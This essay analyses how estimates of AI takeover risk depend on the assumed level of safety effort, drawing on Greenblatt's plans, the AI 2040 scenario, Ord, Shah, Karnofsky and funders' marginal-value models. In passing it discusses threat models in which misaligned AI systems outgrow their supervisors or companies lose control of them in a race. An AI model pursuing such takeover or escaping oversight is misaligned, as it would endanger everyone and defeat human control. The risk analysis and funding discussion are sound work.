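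Changing the weights can only move the headline between the lowest and highest of the risks it averages. Each percentage point of probability moved from one level to another changes the headline by one hundredth of the gap between their risks. Oscar moves 20 points from "much more effort" to the frozen level, where the risk is 30 points higher, which adds 6 points to his headline. He moves another 10 from "trend", where the gap is 20 points, which adds 2. Together, these shifts account for the whole difference between 21% and 29%.

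A headline estimate includes the possibility that safety effort stays frozen, so if the chance of that is *p*, the headline is at least *p* times the frozen-effort risk. The frozen-effort risk is therefore at most 1/*p* times the headline. Oscar thinks frozen effort is 50% likely, so his frozen-effort figure could be at most double his headline, and it is 1.4 times as high. Ruth thinks it is only 5% likely, so hers could be up to 20 times her headline, and it is nearly three times as high. Leaving out the condition can therefore mislead most when the estimator thinks the condition is unlikely to hold.

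The risks in the sum have to come from conditioning on each policy, not from intervening to impose it. For the earlier forecaster who didn't know how hard alignment is, the conditional risks of about 14% and 23% average to about 19%, which is her correct headline number. Using the risks when the level of effort is forced, 27% and 16%, would give about 21%. The error is small here but easy to make, because people who give a risk for each of several policies usually imagine someone adopting the policy, which is closer to forcing it, and then multiply by the chance that it happens.

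### Greenblatt's five levels of effort

Few people have published separate risk estimates for different levels of political will to prevent an AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, does so in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which describes five futures ordered by how much of that will exists. Each future includes a certain amount of lead time, which developers can use for safety work before competition forces them to move on.

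| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely and control the pace of development | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for focused safety work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company spends its lead on safety work | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company works with little support and limited computing power | No dedicated time |
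| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. "No additional safety effort" could describe either D or E. Plan D is roughly the situation of 2025, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place, so it resembles a frozen baseline. Plan E is close to a zero baseline for work aimed at takeover. The figure for the risk "if nobody does more" is therefore about 45%, and the figure for the risk "if nobody tries" is 75%.

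Taken literally, the step from E to D means that a handful of people in each company reduce risk by 30 points. Part of that reduction may be an effect of conditioning, because a company that employs ten such people and lets them act is probably more careful in other ways than a company that has none. Greenblatt's two figures would reflect both differences.

The plans also differ in safety effort and the pace of AI. Under Plan A, researchers do far more work, and AI improves slowly enough for them to finish it. Greenblatt therefore expected the fall from 45% to 7% to come from the two together. An estimate "without additional safety research" that leaves the pace of AI unchanged concerns a smaller change.

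### Six authors and five plans

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors published *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's longer version of the exercise. The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. In the main scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The nonprofit says it would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and describes the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

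*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports figures from a supplement in which Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compares the plan with its alternatives. Lifland assumed that the attempt at each plan begins in early 2029 and estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. The table subtracts that chance from 100% to show the risk. Its last column gives the range of odds that five of the authors put on each plan happening.

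| Plan | What happens | Lifland's takeover risk | Authors' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries verify a slowdown and make almost all AI research public | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows American companies by at least two months | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company slows by at least a month, with no domestic regulation | 60% | 10–20% |
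| D | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of resources on safety | 75% | 25–50% |

The authors give the rest of their probability to other futures, including Plan S (an indefinite halt to frontier development) and a Plan E in which companies spend less than 1% on safety. The difference between C and C+ roughly shows how "existing regulation" affects an estimate. Lifland thinks new domestic rules would lower the risk by about five points, although C+ also allows measures such as tighter export controls.

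All five authors think Plan D is the most likely plan, but Lifland puts it at 25% and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, at 50%. Suppose, for simplicity, that all other futures carry an average risk of 50%. With Lifland's 75% risk estimate for Plan D, his weight gives a headline risk of 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.50, or about 56%, and Larsen's gives about 63%. Doubling the weight on Plan D adds only about six points because Lifland thinks most of the alternatives are dangerous too.

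Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, show the opposite pattern. They give Plan D nearly the same odds, 28% and 30%, but Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt puts the chance of avoiding takeover under that plan at 55% and Kokotajlo at 10%. Plan D therefore contributes about 13 points to Greenblatt's overall risk estimate and 27 points to Kokotajlo's. On this plan, they disagree mainly about whether companies can keep control of AI systems in the race it involves.

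The authors' risk estimates range from 19% to 30% under Plan A, which assumes a great effort, and from 45% to 90% under Plan D, which assumes little. If other experts are similar, their estimates should also differ more when they assume little effort. They could therefore disagree widely about the risk with no additional effort while largely agreeing about what a serious response could do.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. In the scenario's chapter on Plan C, Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at about 20%, while his estimate for Plan A is about 19%. If both used the same definitions, replacing one company's short slowdown with years of international cooperation would lower his estimate by only about one point. More likely, the chapter describes one particular course of events, while the comparison of plans covers many ways of carrying out each plan. Lifland's estimates for Plan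 C differ in the same way, at about 50% in the chapter and 60% in the supplement.

Greenblatt's 19% also replaces the 7% he gave for Plan A in 2025, while his figure for Plan D stayed at about 45%. He links the change to new definitions that match those of *AI 2040*, and says that how much the plan reduces risk depends heavily on how well people carry it out. A nearly ideal version would have about half the risk. So risk estimates under a label such as "strong international agreement" can differ by a factor of two, as much as Ord's business-as-usual and all-things-considered figures do.

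### When the condition goes missing

Press reports of *AI 2040* also differ on the condition attached to its headline number. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports without any condition that members of the team put the chance of misaligned AI literally causing human extinction at 10% to 30%. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese article, gives the same range while explaining what will happen if nobody carries out Plan A. A reader of the Hungarian article would take the range as an all-things-considered estimate, while a reader of the Japanese one would take it as the risk without the recommended effort.

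Confusing the overall risk with the risk without Plan A matters little here, because the estimated chance of Plan A is at most 15%. The overall risk must therefore be at least 85% of the risk without Plan A. If the risk without it is 30%, the overall risk is at least 25.5%. The two figures could differ substantially only if Plan A were judged much more likely.

The more important difference is that the published range covers extinction, while the table above covers takeover. If about a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, as Greenblatt estimated, the rough headline figure of 56% for takeover implies a 14% risk of extinction. A member of this team could therefore put takeover risk above one half and extinction risk near the bottom of the published range.

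### A fixed budget with two different risks

Both *AI 2040* and Greenblatt's plans change many things at once. In late 2025, a participant in an online discussion used a simpler baseline that fixes the share of resources an AI company spends on preventing takeover. They assumed that the company always spends 5%, on top of any safety work that pays for itself commercially, and that it never slows down for long.

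The participant then split the problem into two steps. The company must first produce AI systems that it can trust to do all further safety work. Those systems must then keep later ones safe while the other 95% of resources goes to making AI more capable. The participant estimated the chance of failing at the first step as about 70% if the company allocates its safety budget as companies do by default, and about 25% if it allocates the budget ideally. They estimated the chance of failing at the second step as about 20%.

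Combining the two steps gives a total risk of 76% (1 − 0.30 × 0.80) with the default allocation and 40% (1 − 0.75 × 0.80) with the ideal one, on the same budget. An estimate that fixes only the share of spending therefore leaves out how the money is allocated, which on these figures changes the total risk by 36 percentage points.

The participant called the modelling crude and thought outcomes would mostly be better in practice than these estimates, since companies might slow down or not try to hand over safety work. Another participant objected that one input was far too pessimistic. They argued that by the time AI systems can take over safety work, companies will also need them to show good judgement in capability research, so the skill should exist for both. The first participant later agreed that the input was too high but did not settle on a new value. Lowering it would narrow the gap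 between the two allocations, but the default would still be worse unless the change were very large.

In a separate discussion, a commenter used the weighted sum implicitly. They expected doom to prevail if people made only small efforts to avoid it, but put the overall chance at 20% to 30% because they thought people would make substantial efforts. If "prevail" means a risk above 50%, a headline number of 30% implies a less than 60% chance that people make only small efforts, and a headline number of 20% implies a less than 40% chance.

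Their opponent thought doom more likely than safety. But most of the opponent's remaining hope also depended on effort, with people agreeing not to build dangerous AI for several years. The opponent put the chance of this at about 20%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how likely a strong response is, and better evidence about the difficulty of alignment would not settle that part.

### One person at several levels

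The next table lists the cases where the same person estimated the risk for more than one level of safety effort. The last column shows the higher estimate divided by the lower one.

| Person | With less effort | With more effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all risks together | Business as usual: 1 in 3 | The effort he expects: 1 in 6 | 2 |
| Shah, first figures | No action from longtermists: 10% | The effort he expects: 5% | 2 |
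| Shah, first figures | No action from longtermists: 10% | Surprisingly much action: 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 | 2.5 or 3.0 |
| Shah, revised | No action from longtermists: about 15% | The effort he expects: about 9% | 1.7 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Plan E: 75% | Plan D: 45% | 1.7 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Plan D: 45% | Plan A: 7% | 6.4 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Plan D: 45% | Plan A: 19% | 2.4 |
| Lifland, 2026 | Plan D: 75% | Plan A: 28% | 2.7 |

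Nearly all the ratios lie between 1.7 and 3. Clarke and colleagues' survey of a larger group found a similar ratio. Among respondents from three communities, the median estimate of risk without further work was 2.5 times the median unconditional estimate, although the mean was only 1.4 times as high.

The rows don't all compare the same things, so they don't show that safety effort generally cuts risk by a factor of about two. Ord's one in six and Shah's 5% are all-things-considered estimates, whereas the Plan A figures assume that an extraordinary effort has taken place. The ratio comparable to Ord's is Lifland's 75% divided by his headline estimate, which is only 1.3 using the rough 56% calculated above. Lifland thinks an extraordinary effort would greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't expect one, so the possibility barely lowers his headline estimate.

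Ratios of risks are also compressed when the risks are high, because no probability can exceed 100%. If an estimator's headline is 75%, their no-additional-effort figure can be at most a third higher. Odds have no such limit. A 75% risk is odds of 3 to 1 and a 28% risk is odds of about 0.4 to 1, so Lifland's estimates imply that Plan A cuts the odds by a factor of nearly eight. Greenblatt's 2026 figures imply a factor of about three and a half. Lifland and Greenblatt seem to agree about how much Plan A would help if we compare ratios of risks, but Lifland's estimated reduction is more than twice as large by ratios of odds.

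### What one person's series can establish

Comparing one person's estimates removes a major source of confusion, because the same views about technology lie behind all of them. Oscar's and Ruth's headline numbers could differ for many reasons, but Lifland's risk estimates under Plan C and Plan D differ mainly because the plan has changed.

But the entries aren't separate pieces of evidence, as Shah's anchored guesses showed. Ord's two figures, like Shah's first pair, differ by a factor of exactly two. People tend to say "half" when they believe something helps but have no measurement of how much, so the agreement may show only that Ord and Shah both chose a round number.

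The estimated risk falls as effort rises in every series, which is unsurprising. Anyone who believes that safety work helps will order the numbers that way, and people who don't believe it have little reason to publish such a series. *AI 2040* recommends one of the plans it compares, which gave its contributors a further reason to see large differences between them. They also worked together for about a year, so their six opinions are not independent. Lifland says that he is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His table is therefore good evidence of what he thinks about the order of the plans, but poor evidence of the size of the gaps between them.

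A larger panel would help with some of this. Its organisers could ask different people about different levels of effort, so that nobody could anchor one answer on another, and could include forecasters who have no stake in any plan. They still couldn't check most of the answers, because at most one level of effort will happen and nobody will observe the risk at the others. Even at that level, people will see only one outcome, if they survive to see it, and one outcome isn't enough to tell a risk of 45% from one of 75%.

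The weights are easier to test, because people can see how much effort was made. By the end of the decade it should be fairly clear whether the world took something like Plan D. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the race happens, Larsen's 50% scores 0.25 and Lifland's 25% scores 0.56. If it doesn't, they score 0.25 and 0.06. One result wouldn't show who forecasts better in general, but both could build a record by also forecasting smaller steps, such as whether Congress will pass a federal AI law in a given year. If an estimator publishes only a headline number, nobody can test even the weights.

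## From the estimate to the value of further work

Someone deciding whether to fund safety research, or to spend a career on it, needs to know how much her contribution would reduce the risk, given everyone else's work. A single probability of catastrophe isn't enough to work this out, whatever baseline it assumes, because the reduction is the difference between the risk without her contribution and the risk with it.

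### Deriving the marginal value

Let r(E) be the risk of catastrophe when the world's total safety effort is E, measured in any convenient unit, such as one researcher working for a year. The *marginal value* of safety work is the fall in risk that one more unit produces:

marginal value = r(E) − r(E + 1)

Each term is the risk if someone sets the level of effort, because a donor wants to know what effect her money would have. Subtracting the risks given that someone only learns the level can make safety work look harmful, as it did for the forecaster who was unsure how hard alignment is.

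A no-additional-effort estimate supplies at most the first term. Suppose two estimators both put the risk at 40% if effort stays flat. One thinks a thousand more researchers would bring it down to 30%, and the other thinks 39.9%. Their published estimates are the same, but they disagree a hundredfold about the value of those researchers.

Subtracting an estimator's expected-effort figure from her zero-effort figure gives a different quantity, the value of all the work together:

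r(0) − r(E) = [r(0) − r(1)] + [r(1) − r(2)] + … + [r(E − 1) − r(E)]

Each bracket is the marginal value of one unit of effort, starting with the first. The value of joining now is the next bracket, r(E) − r(E + 1), which isn't in the sum. By Shah's original figures, 10% without longtermists and 5% with them, everything he expects longtermists to do lowers the risk by five percentage points in total. Dividing that by the number of longtermists gives the average value of a longtermist, which equals the value of one more only if each helps equally.

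A headline number does put a ceiling on the marginal value of further work, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. The forum post *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off* uses Ord's figures this way. It asks how much effective altruists should pay to remove 0.01 percentage points of existential risk. Ord puts the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, which is a hundredth of that amount, so eliminating it is worth at most a hundredth of the price. For AI, which he puts at one in ten, the ceiling is a thousand times the price, too high to rule out any realistic project.

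### Two curves

The two curves below are made up to illustrate shapes, not sizes. Both show effort in multiples of today's level, and "an extra tenth" always means a tenth of today's effort, whatever level it is added to.

On the first curve, the risk is 40% at today's effort and falls with the square root of effort:

r(E) = 40% / √E

| Total effort | Risk | Fall from an extra tenth |
|---|---|---|
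| Today's | 40% | 1.9 points |
| 4 times today's | 20% | 0.25 points |
| 16 times today's | 10% | 0.03 points |

Between the first row and the last, the headline estimate falls from 40% to 10%, a factor of four, while the marginal value of a new researcher falls by a factor of about sixty. Someone who assumed that this value falls in proportion to the estimate would overestimate it in the last row by a factor of about fifteen.

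Even two known points on a curve don't determine the marginal value. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* suggests that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of effort achieves the same amount. A logarithmic curve that falls from 40% today to 10% at sixteen times today's effort drops 7.5 percentage points with each doubling. On that curve, an extra tenth of today's effort removes about 1 point today and 0.07 points at the sixteenfold level, roughly half and twice the amounts in the table, respectively.

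The second curve starts out almost flat:

r(E) = 1 / (1 + (E/8)²)

| Total effort | Risk | Fall from an extra tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 98.5% | 0.32 points |
| 8 times today's | 50% | 0.62 points |
| 32 times today's | 6% | 0.03 points |

The odds of avoiding catastrophe here are (E/8)², so doubling effort quadruples them. A curve like this might describe measures that help little until they are nearly complete, such as an inspection agreement that most countries have yet to join. The extra tenth does the most good at about 4.6 times today's effort, where the risk is 75% and the extra tenth removes 0.8 points. On this curve, an estimator who switches from a frozen baseline to one with eight times as much effort should roughly halve her risk figure and double her estimate of the marginal value of effort.

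On this curve too, the average value of past work is a poor guide to the value of further work. At today's effort, past work has removed about 0.15 points per tenth, half of what the next tenth will remove. At thirty-two times today's effort, the average is 0.29 points per tenth, more than eight times what the next tenth will remove.

Uncertainty about how much effort there will be is another reason the headline estimate can mislead about marginal value. On the first curve, suppose effort is equally likely to stay at today's level or to rise to sixteen times as much. The headline estimate is then the average of 40% and 10%, or 25%. The expected value of an extra tenth of today's effort is the average of 1.9 and 0.03 percentage points, or about 0.95, and nearly all of it comes from the case where effort stays at today's level. A reader who finds 25% on the curve and measures the slope there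 gets 0.47, half the right answer.

### Which part of the curve we are on

Karnofsky's essay on minimal dignity, which put the chance of avoiding takeover above 10% even if the specialist field hardly grows, is mainly about how much further work improves the odds. He writes that things could go many different ways, and that marginal effort is most valuable in such a situation. He says humanity isn't stuck at the bottom of the "logistic success curve", and "every bit of improvement in the situation helps our odds".

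A logistic curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The second curve above is logistic when the chance of success is plotted against the number of times effort has doubled. Karnofsky's bound is consistent with the steep part of that curve. Where the risk is 90%, a tenth more effort removes 0.68 percentage points, slightly more than where the risk is 50%. But his bound doesn't prove that the world is on such a curve, because the risk could also be 85% at every level of effort that anyone is likely to reach.

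His case for the middle depends on there being no decisive argument for doom. He considers three: that AI systems might outgrow their supervisors before anyone has built safe systems of roughly human level to help, that human-level ability might come with ambitious, misaligned aims, and that a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even when aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He finds each plausible but puts each below 50%. If each had a 40% chance of being true, independently, the chance that at least one holds would be 78%. The remaining 22% would fit his claim of a better than 10% chance of success, but it is lower than "less than 50% likely" suggests when applied to the arguments one at a time.

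Karnofsky contrasts his view with one he often hears: "We're screwed unless we get a miracle." People who hold it conclude that almost nothing matters except buying time for the miracle and finding unexpectedly brilliant people who might produce it. The second curve can represent this view if 80 replaces 8 in the formula, so that even odds require eighty times today's effort. The risk at today's effort is then 99.98%, and 10% more effort lowers it by about 0.003 percentage points, a hundredth of the reduction before. Most people would call both 98.5% and 99.98% "almost certain", although ordinary work is much less worthwhile at the higher figure.

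The advice to look for a miracle makes sense on that flatter curve. Suppose a new idea could make the problem so much easier that today's effort gave a 50% chance of success. A one-in-a-thousand chance of finding that idea would add 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success, about fifteen times as much as the extra tenth of ordinary work. The dispute is therefore about how far away the steep part of the curve is, which neither side can measure.

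Karnofsky thinks that if many things can help, the field needs people who communicate well and have good reputations with regulators and the public, as well as time and talent. He suspects that some researchers prefer the miracle view because it excuses them from such work, though he says he dislikes making such accusations. In a companion essay he lists four kinds of work where a small improvement could matter: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. He calls helping AI companies the trickiest of the four, with the greatest potential for harm. He discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns a significant stake in it.

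Shah seems to have expected much less from additional effort. He guessed that the risk would be one in 25 or one in 30 if longtermists took a surprising amount of action. Someone asked him whether returns fall steeply from the current point, or whether future effort will achieve most of the easy gains that remain, leaving little for anyone who does more than expected. He said the second was closer. On the first curve, doubling all effort would reduce a risk of 5% to 3.5%, or one in 28, which lies between his two guesses. He didn't say how much extra action he had in mind, so the match may be a coincidence.

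His reasoning applies less to someone deciding in 2026 than it seems to. If effort will rise to sixteen times today's level whatever she does, her work should be valued at that level, where it adds 0.03 points per tenth on the first curve. But this assumes that others will join before powerful AI arrives. If they don't, her work adds to a level of effort closer to today's, and at today's level it is worth sixty times as much.

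### Mistakes in the conversion

A common mistake is to estimate the value of one's contribution by multiplying a frozen-effort risk by one's share of future effort. Suppose that risk follows the first curve and that ten funders will pay equal shares of the growth from today's effort to sixteen times as much. One of them reasons that the risk is 40% if nobody does more and that she will pay for a tenth of the growth, so her contribution lowers the risk by four percentage points. If she withdrew, effort would be 14.5 times today's instead of 16, and the risk would be 10.5% instead of 10%. Her contribution therefore lowers the risk by half a percentage point, about an eighth of her estimate.

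Part of her error is assuming that the ten funders together remove all 40 points of risk, when they remove only 30. But an equal share of the 30 is still three points, six times as much as the risk would rise if she withdrew. Any one funder could leave without raising the risk much, because the other nine would already have paid for the most useful work, but if all ten left, the risk would rise by 30 points.

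The Shapley value, a method economists use to divide credit, averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. It gives each of the ten identical funders three points. That is a reasonable way to assign credit, but someone deciding whether to give needs to know what would change if she didn't. The method is also hard to use in practice. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to set a minimum standard for such grants, lists randomised trials as impossible and Shapley values as "even more impossible". It rates direct estimates of the reduction in risk as feasible with effort, and recommends them only with a "maybe".

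People also forget that someone else might have done the work. Suppose a researcher takes a job on a company's safety team, and that if she had refused, there was an 80% chance the company would have hired someone 90% as good. Her contribution is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28% of what she achieves in the job. That may be too low, because the person she displaced may find other safety work. If there is a 50% chance that he does, and he is just as useful there, her contribution rises to 64%. If the baseline holds headcount fixed, her joining either displaces someone, in which case she adds value only by being better at the job, or raises headcount above the baseline.

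The third mistake is to count a future response both in the risk and in the benefit. A campaigner wants governments to pay for sixteen times as much safety work, which would lower the risk from 40% to 10%. She thinks they have a 50% chance of doing so anyway, which makes her headline 25%, and that her campaign would raise the chance to 60%:

0.40 × 40% + 0.60 × 10% = 22%

Her campaign lowers the risk by three percentage points. But if she publishes an estimate of 10% that takes the governments' response for granted, she can't then subtract three points for helping to bring that response about, because the estimate already treats it as certain. Readers make the same mistake when they halve Ord's one in six on the grounds that people will surely start to take the danger seriously, since he had already lowered his estimate to account for that.

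The campaign also shows that marginal value can come from moving probability between levels of effort, not only from the slope of a curve. On Lifland's figures for *AI 2040*, takeover risk is 75% in Plan D's race and 28% in Plan A's international slowdown, so each percentage point of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A lowers overall takeover risk by 0.47 percentage points.

### How funders set the counterfactual

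A *counterfactual* is what would have happened otherwise. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, illustrates the term in its glossary with an estimate of what would have happened without one philanthropy's support. For an AI safety grant, this is an excluded-group baseline in which the excluded group is a single funder. Everyone else carries on, including any other funder who might have paid for the same project.

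Coefficient also created the framework that 80,000 Hours later developed for comparing problems. The 80,000 Hours version breaks the good that an extra person or dollar does into three factors:

- Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do.
- Solvability is the share of the remaining problem that people would solve by doubling the direct effort on it.
- Neglectedness depends on how much effort people already devote to it, so that a little more is a large percentage increase.

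Multiplying the three factors gives the marginal value of further work. Suppose that AI poses a 10% risk of catastrophe, that doubling the effort would remove a tenth of that risk, and that the world spends $1 billion a year. The scoring tables treat $1 billion as equal to 10,000 people. Doubling the effort would therefore add the equivalent of 10,000 people and lower the risk by one percentage point, so each extra person would lower it by one in a million. 80,000 Hours warns against relying on such absolute figures and uses the scores mainly to compare problems.

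The solvability factor needs care because doubling effort is a big step. On the first curve, doubling effort always removes 29% of the remaining risk. The formula spreads that reduction evenly over the doubling, so at today's level it gives 1.2 points for a 10% increase in effort, but the first 10% removes 1.9 points. On the second curve, solvability depends on the baseline. Doubling today's effort removes about 4% of the remaining risk, while going from eight to sixteen times today's effort removes 60%.

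The baseline also affects the value of further work through neglectedness. Manifund's total for philanthropic AI safety funding more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. An estimator who updates only this figure will cut the value of an extra dollar by more than two thirds, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight. That could be true on the early part of the second curve, where an extra dollar does more good when other people are spending more. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can sometimes increase, but thinks diminishing returns are the norm for whole problems.

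For neglectedness, 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by groups consciously trying to solve the problem. Unintended help, such as a company testing its product to avoid lawsuits, should be counted under solvability, because it reduces what doubling direct effort would achieve. Including it under neglectedness too would count it twice. The framework has no general method for future effort, but 80,000 Hours suggests considering where resources are heading and how likely someone else is to step in. An AI safety estimate depends heavily on both questions, so the estimator still has to resolve most of the difficulty.

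Funders sometimes ask what their last dollar will achieve after they have funded everything better. One estimate from Cotra's work on this question at Open Philanthropy was roughly $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk. The estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, which could absorb a great deal of money. She regarded it as a conservative floor on what the last dollar could achieve, and thought AI work was more cost-effective. One reader asked what use a floor was. A funder deciding which projects to accept would learn more from an upper limit on what the last dollar could achieve, since any project that does better than that is clearly worth funding.

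Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes for donors, released a model in 2023 that estimates the effect of $1,000 spent "on the current margin". It assumes that an existential-risk project cuts the yearly risk by some proportion, and users can enter their own estimate of that risk. The estimated benefit is therefore proportional to the baseline. A project that removes 1% of the risk lowers it by 0.2 percentage points if the user enters a total risk of 20%, and by 0.1 points if they enter 10%.

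This is reasonable if the second user thinks the technology is less dangerous, but not if she enters a lower risk because she expects other people to do more. On the first curve, adding a tenth of today's effort cuts the remaining risk by 4.7% at today's effort and by 0.3% at sixteen times that effort. She should have reduced the proportion by a factor of fifteen as well as lowering the risk. Rethink Priorities acknowledges the general problem that the model draws each input separately, although some of them probably ought to vary together.

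Rethink Priorities' newer model directs real money. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, from May 2026, describes how the model estimates the cost-effectiveness of several charitable funds "at the margin today", and how fast it falls as each fund receives more money. According to the announcement, allocations based on average or historical cost-effectiveness can become outdated. The model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, and lowers a fund's marginal value each time the fund receives money (Rethink Priorities, *Methodology*). Marginal cost-effectiveness is the right quantity to estimate, and this method is much better than multiplying a headline risk by a share of the effort.

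Two of its simplifications matter for AI safety. The model assumes that marginal value always falls as a fund grows, so it can't represent the rising part of the second curve. It also moves a fund along its curve according to the fund's own grants, although other donors' grants move it too. A curve drawn in May 2026 would need redrawing after Coefficient's large commitments that August. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists the limited modelling of how donors influence one another among the main weaknesses. The organisation says elsewhere that such effects are hard to model because there is little data on what a funder would have done otherwise. It expects them to be larger in fields with more money, where several funders could make any given grant, and AI safety is becoming such a field.

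### One person's chance of making a difference

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Elliott Thornley applies the same distinction to individuals. In a Pascal's mugging, someone demands a sacrifice in return for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. People who worry that a career in AI safety is one often hear that it can't be, because p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, is high.

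Thornley replies with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a "bajillion", but he says that this can't be a mugging, because the probability of hell is 50%. His argument fails because what matters is the chance that giving him your wallet makes a difference. In the notation used here, the 50% is r(E), whereas the chance that matters is r(E) − r(E + 1).

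In the comments, someone defended the argument by saying that it usually concerns what society or a government should do. Thornley agreed that the argument works in that case. If the risk is high, the chance that a government could greatly reduce it is probably not tiny, and he was happy to leave that premise unstated. He thought the corresponding premise about one person was far too doubtful to leave implicit. The curves support this distinction. On the first curve, a society that raises its effort sixteenfold lowers the risk by 30 points, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how much the next researcher to join would lower it.

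He still thinks an individual's chance is high enough, because the outcome is very much undecided and most readers are within about four degrees of separation of presidents and the heads of AI companies. This shows only that the chance is not astronomically small. One commenter asked him to estimate it, given everyone else working on the problem.

The available figures vary enormously. If today's effort is 1,100 people, the count from September 2025, then on the first curve one more person reduces the probability of catastrophe by one in 5,500 today, and by one in 350,000 if effort has grown sixteenfold. The example using 80,000 Hours' scores gave one in a million. A 2023 analysis imagined twelve $100 million projects to reduce existential risk and judged nine of them at least possible. On average, those nine would reduce the risk by between 0.002 and 0.07 percentage points per $1 billion.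 At those rates, a $1 million donation would reduce it by between one in 50 million and one in 1.4 million. The first curve gives far larger reductions than any of the nine projects, which is a reason not to take their size seriously.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely act to prevent or insure against risks of one in a million. Some of these figures are at least that large and others are smaller. The smaller ones might still matter, because small contributions add up. Another commenter on Thornley's post imagined an enormous number of such actions that together would be certain to save everyone. Refusing each one because its chance of success is tiny would send everyone to hell. At the most favourable of the nine rates, a thousand donors giving $1 million each would together remove 0.07 points. Nobody would call it a mugging if a single donor gave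 the whole billion, so it would be odd to call it one when a thousand donors do. This argument works only if the total is large enough to care about. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger who uses research on existential risk to exploit someone committed to maximising expected value, so a large possible future doesn't by itself make an offer a good one.

The marginal value can also be negative, since work intended to make AI safer may make it more dangerous. When a reader raised this, Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should weigh the chance of causing doom along with the chance of averting it. Rethink Priorities included this possibility in its 2023 model. Its placeholder values gave a large project on AI misalignment a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If the project had an effect, the chance that it helped was 70%, and any harm was 30% as large as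 the help would have been. With these values, the expected harm cancels about an eighth of the expected benefit. If the chance of helping were 55% and the harm were as large as the help, it would cancel more than four fifths of the benefit.

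## Writing an estimate that states its baseline

An estimator can spare readers from reconstructing her baseline by publishing a single all-things-considered figure, or several conditional figures, each for a different level of safety effort.

### One figure or several

Ord prefers the single figure because it is usually unclear exactly what a condition holds fixed. But he liked Shah's condition, "without action from longtermists", so he seems to object more to vague conditions than to conditions in general.

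Others think a risk estimate should state the scenario it assumes. One reader of Ord's table argued that people's choices shape the future, so estimators should give the risk for each course society might take, and the probability of that course. In an online discussion of p(doom), a participant who works on preventing AI takeover said the useful numbers are mostly chances of a bad outcome given some level of misalignment and some strategy against it. This participant constantly had to choose between projects that help in worlds like Greenblatt's Plan A and those that help in worlds like Plan D, and an overall figure doesn't help with that choice. They still thought it would be crazy never to give one.

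Another participant compared a bare probability to an average. Two people who each report an average of seven may think they agree, even if their lists share no numbers. Ingrid and Ruth, the invented forecasters who both publish 21%, are in the same position.

Stating an estimate's conditions can also cause confusion. Someone in the discussion suggested asking for the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. A critic replied that developers will use whatever techniques exist at the time, so the answer could greatly overstate the risk. The critic added that people would keep mistaking it for a forecast of the current course. Another suggestion was to drop the probability and ask for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. That question also leaves open whose policy is meant and whether "prevent" means a risk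 of 10%, 1% or zero.

The choice depends on who will use the number, because the estimator should fix whatever that reader controls and forecast the rest. A minister who sets a research budget needs the risk at each budget he could choose, with a forecast of how everyone else will respond. Someone storing seeds and tools for the survivors of a collapse can't change how much safety work the world does, so she needs the risk averaged over every level of effort. An estimator who doesn't know who will read the estimate can give both kinds of figure.

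### Regulation: the world without the proposed rule

American agencies need a baseline to estimate the costs and benefits of a new rule. Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), asks them for the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action. The version in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The White House's list of memoranda shows no later change up to late June 2026.

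The Environmental Protection Agency gives its analysts nearly the same definition and calls it a "no action" baseline. EPA (2017) also tells them to raise questions about the baseline early, because its level of detail determines which analyses they can do later. "No action" applies only to the proposed rule, so the baseline still includes changes in markets and regulation by other agencies.

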